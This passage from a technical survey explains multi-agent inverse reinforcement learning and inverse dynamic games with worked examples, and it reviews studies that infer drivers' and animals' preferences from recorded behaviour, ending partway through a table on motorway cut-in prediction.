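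If the same people meet repeatedly, the order of their actions can supply the missing information. Suppose two delivery drivers meet at a depot gate 1,000 times, and each responds to what the other did last time. One of them goes 60% of the time after the other waited and 10% of the time after the other went. The log-odds of going are 0.41 in the first case, which equals the precision times v, and −2.20 in the second, which equals minus the precision times c. The ratio c/v is therefore 5.4 whatever the precision, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 8.3.

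If the two drivers behave alike, each goes 40% of the time overall. They would also go 40% of the time if the two rates were 52% and 22%, which would make c/v about 16. An observer who recorded only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

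## Estimating rewards when actions unfold over time

At the depot gate, every encounter offers the two drivers the same choices and payoffs. In a Markov game, people choose actions partly for their later consequences, so an observer has to infer both their rewards and the value they place on what might happen next.

### A driver beside an entry ramp

Suppose a driver on a motorway sees a car joining from a ramp and can either ease off or hold speed. If the cars end up too close, both have to brake hard, which lowers the driver's reward by 10. Given how joining drivers usually react, hard braking happens 5% of the time after easing off and 25% of the time after holding speed.

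The driver eases off in 73% of encounters. If the precision is 1, easing off must be worth 1 more overall than holding speed. Easing off also avoids an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in later braking, so its immediate reward must be 1 lower than that of holding speed. The driver therefore dislikes easing off, though an observer who applied a one-shot method to the same choices would conclude that the driver likes it. If joining drivers became more careful, so that holding speed led to hard braking only 10% of the time, this driver would ease off in 38% of encounters, but the one-shot model would still predict 73%.

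In general, the value to player i of a joint action a in state s is

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′)

Here Vᵢ(s′) is the continuation value, the total discounted reward that player i expects from the next state onwards. The observer doesn't know this value in advance. The loss of 10 is a sum of later rewards, and it depends on which driver brakes first. If the loss were only 5, the same 73% would mean that the driver's immediate rewards for easing off and holding speed were equal.

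### The first formulations

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues inferred separate rewards for several uncoordinated traffic signals. A central controller then ran all the signals by maximising a weighted sum of these rewards. Natarajan and colleagues report that the controller significantly outperformed the behaviour it had learned from.

This approach treats the other signals as part of the environment while it learns each reward, so it needs the same inputs as single-agent IRL and is easy to extend to more signals. It is most likely to fail if the signals were already responding to each other. The weighted sum also requires rewards on a common scale, which behaviour alone doesn't provide.

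Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, modelled the interaction itself. They treated each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the Q values. The whole Markov game is in equilibrium if every one of these one-shot games is. When the observer knows both players' policies and how actions change the state, the continuation values follow from the rewards:

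Vᵢ = (I − γG)⁻¹ · B · rᵢ

The vector rᵢ lists player i's reward for every state and joint action. The matrix B averages these rewards over the players' policies, G contains the probabilities of moving between states under those policies, and I is the identity matrix. Every continuation value is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the equilibrium conditions are still linear inequalities, as in one-shot games.

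Lin and colleagues derived conditions for five solution concepts:

- In a cooperative strategy, the players maximise their total reward, even if one of them loses by it.
- In a coordination equilibrium, each player gets the highest payoff possible, as when both hunters hunt stag.
- In an adversarial equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating, and a deviation by one player never hurts the other.
- The remaining two are the correlated equilibrium and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.

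For the first three, they chose the rewards that satisfied the conditions while staying as close as possible to a prior guess. For the other two, they used a linear program that favours rewards under which the observed play comes close to the best possible total.

They tested four of the methods on small grids where two players each try to get home without colliding. The table shows the error in the recovered rewards on one grid, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The older method, from 2012, assumes a Nash equilibrium and infers one player's rewards at a time.

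| How the players behaved | Method for that behaviour | Single-agent IRL | Older Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

Lin and colleagues attribute these very low errors partly to strong prior information, such as the assumption that most rewards are zero, and to players who followed the equilibrium exactly. The prior mattered even more in a simulated soccer game, where a player using recovered rewards faced an opponent using the true rewards. With a vague prior, the player using recovered rewards won none of the 5,000 rounds and the opponent won 32%. When the prior also specified which rewards should be equal, such as those for shooting from the same spot, the player using recovered rewards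 won 20% and the opponent 25%.

Missing data also reduced accuracy. When the researchers hid the players' behaviour in one of the grid game's 72 states and assumed random play there, the Nash method's error rose from 0 to 0.052. With 15 states hidden, the error reached 0.117, slightly higher than the older method's error with complete data.

These methods require the dynamics, the solution concept and both players' policies in every state. Choosing the wrong solution concept is probably the most harmful mistake, because it changes the conditions the rewards must satisfy. The calculations take polynomial time in the number of states and actions, but even the small grid has 1,152 unknown rewards per player. Liao and colleagues extend their feature-based approach, which has fewer unknowns, to zero-sum Markov games.

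### A joint distribution that the observer can calculate with

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, a method for games with unknown dynamics and too many states to list. The goal was to choose the rewards that make the recorded trajectories most likely, which requires a solution concept that gives a probability for every joint action. Nash equilibrium doesn't allow for mistakes, and QRE defines the probabilities only indirectly, as the solution to a set of equations.

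Their alternative is the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, it resembles the logit-response process described earlier. The players take turns making logit responses to the others' current actions, and the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. In the stag hunt with the true payoffs from earlier and a precision of 1, a hunter whose partner is hunting stag also chooses stag with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. In the long run, both hunt stag 81% of the time, both hunt hare 11%, and they choose differently 8%.

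For a game with several steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each earlier step, it replaces the rewards with Q values, which include the continuation values and a bonus for randomness in the player's later choices.

Each set of payoffs has only one such pattern, which removes the problem of equilibrium selection but also leaves the model unable to account for conventions. In a village where everyone has always hunted hare, the model would still predict stag 81% of the time if the payoffs were the same.

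In most games, there is no formula for the long-run pattern. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the probability of each joint action with a pseudo-likelihood, the product of each player's probability given what the others did:

P(a₁, …, aₙ | s) ≈ Π_i P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s)

For two hunters who both choose stag, this gives 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91 instead of 0.81. The approximation is wrong for a single outcome, but Yu and colleagues proved that, with enough data from such an equilibrium, maximising it leads to the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood. Each factor contains only one player's reward, so the observer can estimate the players' rewards separately.

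The pseudo-likelihood assumes that people respond to what the others actually do. But Ben decides whether to go to the office without knowing Ann's choice, and comes in on 73% of days whether or not she does. Under the pseudo-likelihood, this would count as evidence that he likes the office equally with and without her, even if he comes in only for her company. The practical version of MA-AIRL would lead to the same mistake, because its reward for each player depends only on the state and that player's own action. This is less of a problem in traffic, where each driver can soon see what the other has done.

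### How the discriminator recovers a reward

Even with the pseudo-likelihood, the exact calculation requires a sum over every possible trajectory. MA-AIRL avoids this by training two neural networks for each player. One is a policy, qᵢ, that tries to imitate the player. The other is a discriminator that estimates the probability that an action came from the recordings and not from the policy:

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s))

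Suppose a recorded driver brakes 80% of the time in some state, while the current policy brakes 50% of the time. For braking, the best discriminator has exp(f) = 0.8, so D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Training adjusts the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log q. Braking scores 0.47 and not braking scores −0.92, so the policy learns to brake more often. Once it also brakes 80% of the time, D is 50% for both actions and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the driver's.

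But f still contains information about the driver. f is log 0.8 for braking and log 0.2 for not braking, and the difference of 1.39 is how much more braking is worth to the driver at a precision of 1. An earlier method, MA-GAIL, uses a discriminator without this structure, so the discriminator contains nothing useful once its output reaches 50%.

The difference of 1.39 still combines the immediate reward with the continuation value. To separate them, Yu and colleagues write

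fᵢ = gᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ · hᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

If h learns how good each state is for the player, g learns the immediate reward. This works in the single-agent version under suitable assumptions. But Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. Any change in h can therefore be offset by a change in g unless the observer restricts g further, and the networks' design partly determines the split between g and h.

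### What MA-AIRL recovered

Yu and colleagues trained software agents on three simulated tasks and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps from each. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The trained agents averaged a return of −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL's policies, −52.8 for MA-GAIL's and −391.3 for random play.

In Keep-Away, the correlation between the learned and true rewards averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.44 for MA-GAIL. A correlation of 0.69 means the learned rewards account for about half of the variation in the true ones. In the cooperative tasks, MA-AIRL learned similar rewards for all the agents without any information that they were cooperating.

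MA-AIRL needs complete recordings and a simulator to run its policies in, but not the equations of the dynamics. Each additional player requires another policy and discriminator. Gruver, Song and colleagues write in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* that existing methods for several agents needed too much data, trained unstably or scaled poorly to large groups. Their method instead learns a single reward function for a large and changing number of similar agents.

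The assumption of one equilibrium may be the most harmful. *MA-UITD* tests methods on Gems, where agents can collect gems alone or together. Half of the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive. MA-AIRL's learned policies never collected the shared gem. Haynam and colleagues' method, MAMQL, learned both kinds of behaviour from the same data.

### Teammates who don't know each other's goals

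People who have just met don't know each other's rewards, so they cannot respond to them. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) first estimate what each person would have come to believe about a teammate, then infer that person's reward given those beliefs.

The method starts with a list of profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. After each action a, it updates the belief b in each profile m by Bayes' rule:

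new b(m) ∝ P(a | m) · b(m)

For example, suppose a rescuer thinks a new teammate is equally likely to be a searcher, who searches 60% of the time, or a helper, who searches 20% of the time. After seeing the teammate search twice, the rescuer would be 90% sure that the teammate is a searcher.

The method then infers each person's reward with single-agent IRL, but simulates the teammate according to these changing beliefs. It adjusts the reward weights until the simulated person searches, waits and helps about as often as the real one. An action that looks odd given the teammate's true goals may make sense in light of what the person believed at the time.

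Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue team with a medic and an explorer, using 16 trajectories of 25 steps. Evacuating a victim required both of them. The table shows the explorer's true and inferred weights.

| What the explorer values | True weight | Teammate's goals given | Goals inferred, true profile listed | Goals inferred, true profile not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a call for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
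| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The weight on answering a call ranges from 0.01 to 0.62, yet all three sets of weights produced behaviour close to the demonstrations. For the two sets based on inferred goals, the behaviour differed from the demonstrations no more than separate simulations with the true weights differed from each other. The method therefore captured what the explorer did much better than how much the explorer valued each activity, even when the teammate's goals were known exactly.

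Wrong profiles did more damage, and the weights never settled when the researchers made each agent believe its teammate had the opposite goals. An agent who expects no help with evacuations will not plan for them, so no reward weights can reproduce a record with many evacuations. The method worked well when the simulated agents themselves started out unsure of each other's goals, but Wu and colleagues had not yet tried it on people.

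The observer has to supply the features, the profiles and a simulator that can plan for each person, in addition to the trajectories. The observer can infer different people's rewards in parallel, although each person needs beliefs about every teammate. Wu and colleagues suggest adding the inferred rewards to the list of profiles and repeating the process, which might reduce the dependence on the initial list.

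### Learning from recordings alone

Scientists who record animals or people often have no realistic simulator and can't ask for more data. MA-UITD, published in October 2026, needs only a fixed set of recordings. It assumes that each individual's reward depends on the state it reaches, and is a weighted sum of features that the method learns:

rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′) · wᵢ

Everyone shares the same features Φ, but each individual i has their own weights wᵢ. The method also learns the successor features Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ), which are the total discounted amounts of each feature that individual i can expect after taking action aᵢ in state s, averaged over what the others do. The value of that action to individual i is Ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ.

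Suppose a mouse can expect 6 units of closeness to its partner and 1 unit of time in a favourite corner if it turns left, or 2 and 4 units if it turns right. A mouse that cares only about closeness turns left. A mouse with a weight of 0.2 on closeness and 1 on time in the corner values turning left at 2.2 and turning right at 4.4, so it turns right.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the weights and successor features so that the recorded actions score higher than alternatives drawn from other moments in the recordings. The second makes the successor features consistent over time, so that the total expected now equals the features of the next state plus the discounted total expected from there. The recordings contain the other people's responses, so the method doesn't need a separate model of how they respond.

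The researchers compared MA-UITD with MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three simulated games, after tuning each method's settings. In Spread, two agents cover two landmarks. In Push, an adversary tries to keep the other player from a target. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards.

| Game | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Push, adversary | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
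| Push, other player | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Gems | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

MAMQL's results show that a policy can perform well even when the inferred rewards are wrong. In Push, its policy for the player heading for the target earned −7.44, compared with −7.23 for the demonstrator and −7.89 for MA-AIRL, yet its inferred rewards were uncorrelated with the true ones. MAMQL chooses actions using learned action values and reconstructs the rewards separately, so errors in the rewards need not affect the policy.

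MA-UITD also works with continuous actions, such as movements of any length and direction, though less accurately. The correlation was 0.83 in Spread but only 0.34 for the adversary in Push.

The researchers then applied it to the recorded positions and movements of the five pairs of mice described earlier. Followers seemed to value closeness more than leaders did. At one short distance, this difference had a p-value of 0.026, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with only five pairs.

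The researchers warn that recordings contain little evidence about rewards in states that the animals seldom or never visited. A neural network still estimates rewards for these states, but the estimates depend largely on the network's design and the penalties used in training. Even in the mouse data, observations were sparse at the shortest distances. An experimenter should therefore collect more data before concluding that a mouse dislikes a corner it never enters.

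The method assumes that each individual's expectations match how the others behave. This is probably its most harmful assumption when individuals have just met, the situation Wu and colleagues' method addresses. MA-UITD uses one set of successor features per individual, but the researchers tested it only on pairs and left larger groups to future work.

### Large populations

Modeling each driver separately becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. A mean-field game assumes that everyone is interchangeable and that each person responds only to the mean field, the share of the population in each state. In a mean-field Nash equilibrium, each person's policy is a best response to the mean field, and the mean field is the one that results when everyone follows that policy.

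Some early methods simplified this further by treating the whole population as one decision-maker. Its state is the mean field, its action is a policy for everyone, and its reward is the population's average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) that this approach is valid only when everyone cooperates, because a single decision-maker would choose what is best for the group.

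Suppose drivers choose between a long route that always costs them 36 and a short route that costs 60 times the share of drivers using it. In equilibrium, 60% take the short route, because both routes then cost 36. An observer who knows the 36 wants to infer the 60, which measures how much drivers mind crowding. If the short route costs k times its share x, a cooperating population would minimise the average cost

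36 · (1 − x) + k · x²

which is lowest when x = 18/k. With x at 60%, the observer would conclude that k is 30, half its true value. Selfish drivers ignore the delay they cause others, and the observer mistakes this for tolerance of crowding.

Chen and colleagues instead keep the recorded mean field fixed and look for a reward that makes the typical individual's policy a best response to it. In simulations, this recovered rewards better than the population-level method when people's interests conflicted, and needed fewer samples for comparable results when they cooperated. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) also concludes that the population-level approach gives biased rewards when people don't cooperate. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) develops a method specifically for groups that share an objective.

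Chen and colleagues' method needs recordings of individual behaviour and of the mean field, but can work without known dynamics. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of people, because the method models only one typical person. But it assumes that everyone has the same reward. If half the drivers hate crowding and the other half don't notice it, the method will describe a typical driver who minds it moderately, and can't identify which drivers would pay to avoid it.

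## Inferring drivers' objectives from recorded trajectories

A drone or a roadside camera can record the position of every car at a junction ten times a second. The drivers steer and change speed continuously rather than choosing between a few actions such as going and waiting, and each driver's path depends on what the others are doing. An inverse dynamic game is the problem of inferring the drivers' preferences from such paths. The physics of a moving car is simple enough to write down, so the observer can concentrate on what the drivers want.

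### From costs to paths and back

Researchers in this field usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Driver i's total cost is a weighted sum of features, added up over time:

Jᵢ = Σ_t Σ_k wᵢₖ · φₖ(x_t, u_t)

Here x_t contains the positions, headings and speeds of all the cars at time t, and u_t contains everyone's steering and acceleration. The features φₖ usually measure how far a car's speed is from the speed its driver prefers, how sharply it brakes or turns, how far it strays from its lane, and how close it comes to other cars. The observer assumes that the drivers' plans form a Nash equilibrium. For any set of weights, a computer can look for such plans and compute the resulting paths. The observer searches for the weights whose equilibrium paths come closest to the recorded ones.

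Engineers call the single-driver version of this problem inverse optimal control, which Kalman posed in 1964. With several drivers, even finding the equilibrium for known weights is hard. A common method starts with a guess at everyone's path and approximates the game near those paths by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which a computer can solve exactly. It then moves the paths towards the solution and repeats. The result is usually a local equilibrium, in which no driver gains from a small change of plan but a driver might gain from a large one, such as passing in front of the other car instead of behind it.

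### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The observer also has to decide what kind of plan the drivers make. In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver commits at the start to a whole sequence of steering and acceleration. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver has a rule for responding to the current positions and speeds, and expects the others to respond too.

This choice can change the inferred weights. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and, if neither moved over, would pass 1.5 metres closer than either driver would like. Driver A moves over by 0.5 metres, then driver B does the same, which leaves a shortfall of 0.5 metres. Each driver tries to minimise the square of their own move plus w times the square of the remaining shortfall.

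If the plans are open-loop, A takes B's move of 0.5 metres as fixed. Moving over by x then costs A

x² + w · (1 − x)²

which is lowest at 0.5 metres if w is 1. B's weight is also 1, so B will close half of whatever gap A leaves. If A expects this reaction, moving over by x costs

x² + w · ((1.5 − x) / 2)²

and this is lowest at 0.5 metres only if w is 2. A driver who knows that the other will help has less reason to move, so the same move indicates a stronger wish for space. The difference matters when A meets a parked van, which can't move over. With a weight of 1, A would move 0.75 metres, and with a weight of 2, a full metre.

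Open-loop equilibria are easier to compute. They may also describe drivers who can't see what is coming or don't think about how others will react. A model can allow for some reaction by having drivers make a new open-loop plan every fraction of a second, but within each plan they still ignore how their actions affect others' later choices. The traffic response times described earlier don't show which kind of plan drivers make.

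### Working from noisy recordings

Early methods for inverse dynamic games substituted the recorded paths into the equilibrium conditions and found the weights in the drivers' objectives that came closest to satisfying them. If the recordings are perfect and each objective is a weighted sum of features, these conditions are linear equations in the unknowns, and the observer can solve them for each driver separately.

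Small errors in recorded positions become large errors in acceleration. If each position has an independent error of about 5 centimetres and the camera takes ten readings a second, an acceleration calculated from three successive readings has a typical error of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car's maximum deceleration. Smoothing the path first reduces the error, but it can remove some of the braking and steering that the observer wants to explain.

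Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, estimate the true paths and the weights together. Their method solves

maximise p(y | x, u) over w, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; w) = 0

where y is the noisy recording, p(y | x, u) is its probability if the cars really followed path x with controls u, and λ is a set of auxiliary variables. The equations in G require the paths to obey the physics of the cars and require that no driver could gain from a small change to an open-loop plan. The equilibrium conditions therefore help to fill in what the camera missed. If a car's recorded positions wobble, the method looks for a nearby path that a sensible driver might have taken.

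Peters and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic. Two cars had to reach opposite sides of an open area without colliding, and each driver's cost had five features: distance from the goal near the end, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. They ran their method and an older one, which received smoothed paths, on 880 recordings with varying amounts of noise. Both recovered the weights from perfect recordings, but the older method deteriorated much faster as noise increased. In 104 of the 880 cases, its weights produced a game that the researchers couldn't solve. That number rose to 218 when the recordings included positions and headings but not speeds. The new method had no such failures.

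The new method also did better when the recording stopped partway through the encounter. In one case, a driver turned early to avoid a car that would come close only later. The older method treated the end of the recording as the end of the encounter, so it could account for the turn only by inferring an extreme dislike of being near other cars. The new method included the unrecorded future in the game and inferred a modest dislike. After five observed time steps, its predictions were more accurate than the older method's after fifteen.

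The resulting optimisation problem is harder, so it takes longer to solve and the solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The simulated drivers also played exactly the kind of equilibrium that the method assumes. The tests therefore show that the method works with noisy camera data, but not how well it works with real drivers.

### Allowing for imprecise driving

Real drivers make mistakes as well as being recorded imperfectly. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extended logit choice to continuous steering and acceleration. Their entropic cost equilibrium gives driver i's probability density for action aᵢ in state s as

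πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(−Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))

where Q̄ᵢ is the total cost that the driver can expect after the action, averaged over what the others may do. This is a QRE with feedback policies and a precision of 1. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, each driver's actions follow a normal distribution. The mean is the action that a driver in an exact equilibrium would take, and the spread is smaller when costs rise more steeply on either side of it.

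To infer the weights, the method simulates the drivers, compares the average amount of each feature with the recordings, and adjusts each driver's weights in turn:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − step size × (recorded average of φᵢ − simulated average of φᵢ)

If recorded drivers brake harder than simulated ones, for example, the weight on hard braking falls. The method then solves the game again before adjusting the next driver's weights, because changing one driver's preferences also affects how the others drive.

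Mehr and colleagues applied this to 87 recorded merges at one motorway ramp in China. They modelled the merging driver and the driver behind as players and treated the car in front as a moving obstacle. They compared this game with continuous inverse optimal control, which learned each driver's costs separately and treated all other cars as obstacles, and with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead. Over five seconds, the game predicted positions much more accurately than inverse optimal control and about as well as the intelligent driver model. The table compares average speeds in metres per second and distances in metres.

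| | Recorded | Game | Single-agent method | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of car behind | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance from merging car to car in front | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance from merging car to car behind | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The game came closest on both speeds but was furthest off on both distances, although an interaction model might be expected to help most with spacing. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain. They also describe no separate set of merges for testing, so the comparison shows how well the models reproduce these 87 merges and is weaker evidence of how well they would predict new ones.

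### Four intersections in Washington

In October 2026, Khakpour, Li and colleagues published a much larger test, *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They used video of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three with traffic lights and one without. They fitted a feedback game to 819 vehicles in 370 groups and kept another 96 vehicles in 42 groups for testing. Each group contained up to six vehicles, and a typical recording lasted about eight seconds.

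They estimated ten numbers for each vehicle. Eight are weights for how much the driver cares about keeping to the preferred speed, steering smoothly, accelerating smoothly, keeping a gap to the car ahead, avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, and ending at the right place, speed and heading. The other two are the preferred speed and a perception delay, which makes the driver respond to where the others were a moment ago. The weight on staying in the lane is fixed at 50 for every driver, which sets the scale for the other weights. Comparing weights between drivers therefore assumes that they all care equally about staying in their lane.

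The search tried 28 combinations of the ten numbers for one vehicle, moved on to the next, and then went through all the vehicles a second time. It had to solve the game again for every combination. The estimates for any one driver are rough because there were so few trials and only a few seconds of driving.

The fitted game reproduced the 819 trajectories with an average error of 1.00 metre. To test whether the game accounted for this accuracy, Khakpour and colleagues fitted two variants with the same costs. In the independent variant, each driver responds to fixed predictions of the others' paths. In the cooperative variant, all the drivers minimise their combined cost. The errors were 1.03 and 1.05 metres respectively, so the fit gives almost no reason to prefer one model to another.

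The models differed when predicting vehicles they hadn't been fitted to. Each new vehicle received the average parameters of fitted vehicles making the same kind of movement at the same kind of intersection. The researchers also tested SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, and a single-agent IRL model. They repeatedly fitted the models to nine-tenths of the 370 groups and predicted the rest, giving the models each vehicle's starting state and route but not its final position. The table shows the average position error in metres. A vehicle has a partner if a car it is following or might conflict with comes within 20 metres.

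| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent variant | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative variant | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Single-agent IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's error is 0.47 metres lower than the independent variant's for vehicles with a partner (95% interval 0.31 to 0.65), but only 0.07 metres lower for those without one. We would expect this difference if drivers anticipate each other's responses. The improvement is modest, at about 6% of the error.

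The larger advantages over IRL and SUMO provide little evidence about strategic behaviour, because the game beats IRL by about 0.93 metres whether or not the vehicle has a partner, and its lead over SUMO is larger for vehicles without one. These gaps must come mostly from other differences between the models. For example, the IRL model uses one reward for all drivers, while the game has separate averages for six groups.

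Even the comparison with the independent variant has a weakness, because its drivers expect everyone else to head for their destinations as if the road were empty. A better single-agent model would predict the others from how they usually drive, as in the induced MDP, and might close part of the gap. Khakpour and colleagues also fitted a version of the game without interaction terms, which fitted the original drivers worse but wasn't significantly worse at predicting the 96 new ones. Some of the 0.47 metres may therefore come from the independent variant's poor expectations rather than from the benefit of modelling mutual responses.

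When the models were also given the end point of each of the 96 new vehicles, but not the arrival time, their position errors no longer differed significantly. The errors ranged from 4.09 metres for the cooperative variant to 4.41 for the independent one, with the game at 4.33. The end point determines most of the path, so modelling the interaction can add less to the prediction. The game did follow the recorded speeds and accelerations more closely than SUMO did.

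About 90% of the game's squared position error lay along the direction of travel, so its cars were mostly in the correct lane but ahead of or behind their recorded positions. Part of this error arises because the dataset doesn't record when the traffic lights changed. A driver waiting at a red light could look like one who prefers to go slowly. The researchers worked out from the recordings which movements were permitted and gave this information to every model, but it can't fully replace the missing signal times.

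They also checked that the solutions were close to equilibrium. Where the solver converged, 93% to 94% of drivers could not lower their own cost by more than 1% by changing only their own plan. A different passing order could sometimes be an equilibrium too, and the starting guess helps determine which one the solver finds, so the model's rule for selecting an equilibrium comes from its software and not from the drivers. Given the end points, the model predicted the right order in seven of the eight test pairs where one car waited for another to pass.

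Vehicles simulated with average parameters don't behave like the average recorded vehicle. When the end point was unknown, vehicles given their group's average parameters travelled at 3.72 metres per second, compared with 3.20 in the recordings, and their speeds varied too little. Giving each vehicle the full set of parameters fitted to one randomly chosen driver brought the average speed to 3.00 and reproduced 92% of the recorded variation, up from 81%. Khakpour and colleagues recommend using group averages to predict a particular vehicle and random draws to simulate a realistic population.

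### The weight that the recordings don't reveal

Khakpour and colleagues then asked which of the ten parameters the recordings determine. For 120 vehicles, they changed one parameter at a time across its whole range, kept the rest at their fitted values, and solved the game again. If the position error hardly rose whether they increased or decreased the parameter, they counted it as not identifiable for that vehicle.

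The weights on speed, acceleration and reaching the destination passed this test for at least 94% of vehicles, but the weight on avoiding conflicts failed it for 71% of the vehicles that had a possible conflict. For the typical vehicle, changing this weight a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, left the position error the same to the nearest centimetre.

The reason lies in the formula for the conflict cost. The model predicts how far apart two cars will be 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds later if they hold their course and speed. For a predicted distance of D metres, the cost is proportional to

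w_c · exp(−D² / 18)

where w_c is the weight on avoiding conflicts. In the recordings, typical predicted distances between crossing cars were 9 to 13 metres. At 9 metres, the cost is about one fifty-fifth of what it would be at 3 metres, and at 13 metres it is about one seven-thousandth. Multiplying a cost this small by almost any weight leaves the driver's best path unchanged.

Yet the weight matters a great deal when cars come close. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one vehicle in each pair in time, so that both would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 tight conflicts, which they simulated with different weights. The gaps and decelerations in the table are medians, and a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

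| Weight on avoiding conflicts | Conflicts ending in a collision | Smallest gap (metres) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 | 2.51 |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 | 1.86 |

Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cuts collisions from 43% to 12%. It also makes braking gentler, because the drivers adjust earlier. To eliminate collisions, the researchers also had to make the penalty for physical contact much steeper, because the original penalty was sometimes smaller than a simulated driver's penalty for braking.

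A model can therefore reproduce recorded traffic to within a metre and still describe very poorly what drivers do in an emergency. The better drivers are at staying out of each other's way, the less their paths reveal about how much they want to avoid a crash. Near misses play the same role here as the outcomes that the hunters never reach in the stag hunt.

Among vehicles going straight ahead, the median weight on avoiding conflicts was 199 at the intersection without traffic lights and 68 at those with them. This difference does not establish that drivers are more careful without lights, because the data hardly restrict this weight for most vehicles, and each group at the intersection without lights had only 3 to 22 interacting vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues present the difference as purely descriptive.

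Some parameters that can't be inferred from a car's position may be identifiable from other measurements. The weight on smooth steering has little effect on where a car goes, because the lane fixes its path, but raising it in the simulations lowered the peak sideways acceleration in turns from 4.05 to 1.89 metres per second squared. Recorded turns had a median peak of 1.59, which favours weights at the top of the range the researchers tried. The observer could have found this in the existing recordings by comparing accelerations as well as positions.

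Khakpour and colleagues recommend choosing a conflict weight that meets a safety target. They set it to 1,000, the highest value in their search range, and also set the steering weight to its maximum. Together, the two changes slightly reduced prediction error, from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it makes the 1,000 a design decision rather than a finding about drivers. Inferring the weight requires recordings of closer conflicts, which the researchers plan to use next.

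Changing one parameter at a time can also miss ambiguities. Two weights may each appear identifiable when the other stays fixed, even though raising both together would barely change the paths. This test may therefore undercount the undetermined preferences, whereas the rank condition described earlier covers such combinations.

### Predicting cut-ins on German motorways

Motorway recordings contain many more close encounters. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, to study cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a small gap in the next lane and may force the car behind to brake. Drivers took about 21.5% of what Song defined as opportunities to cut in.

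Song compared an older game, whose payoffs came from formulas for acceleration and braking, with four models that learned weights from the recordings. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older physics-based game | 4.4% | 39.0% | 59.8% |
| Basic features, other driver not strategic | 46.7% | 33.4% | 75.1% |
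| More features, other driver strategic | 51.0% | 24.0% | 76.4% |
| Recent history added | 42.0% | 49.0% | 72.1% |
| Basic features plus simulated physics | 5.3% | 26.0% | 66.4% |

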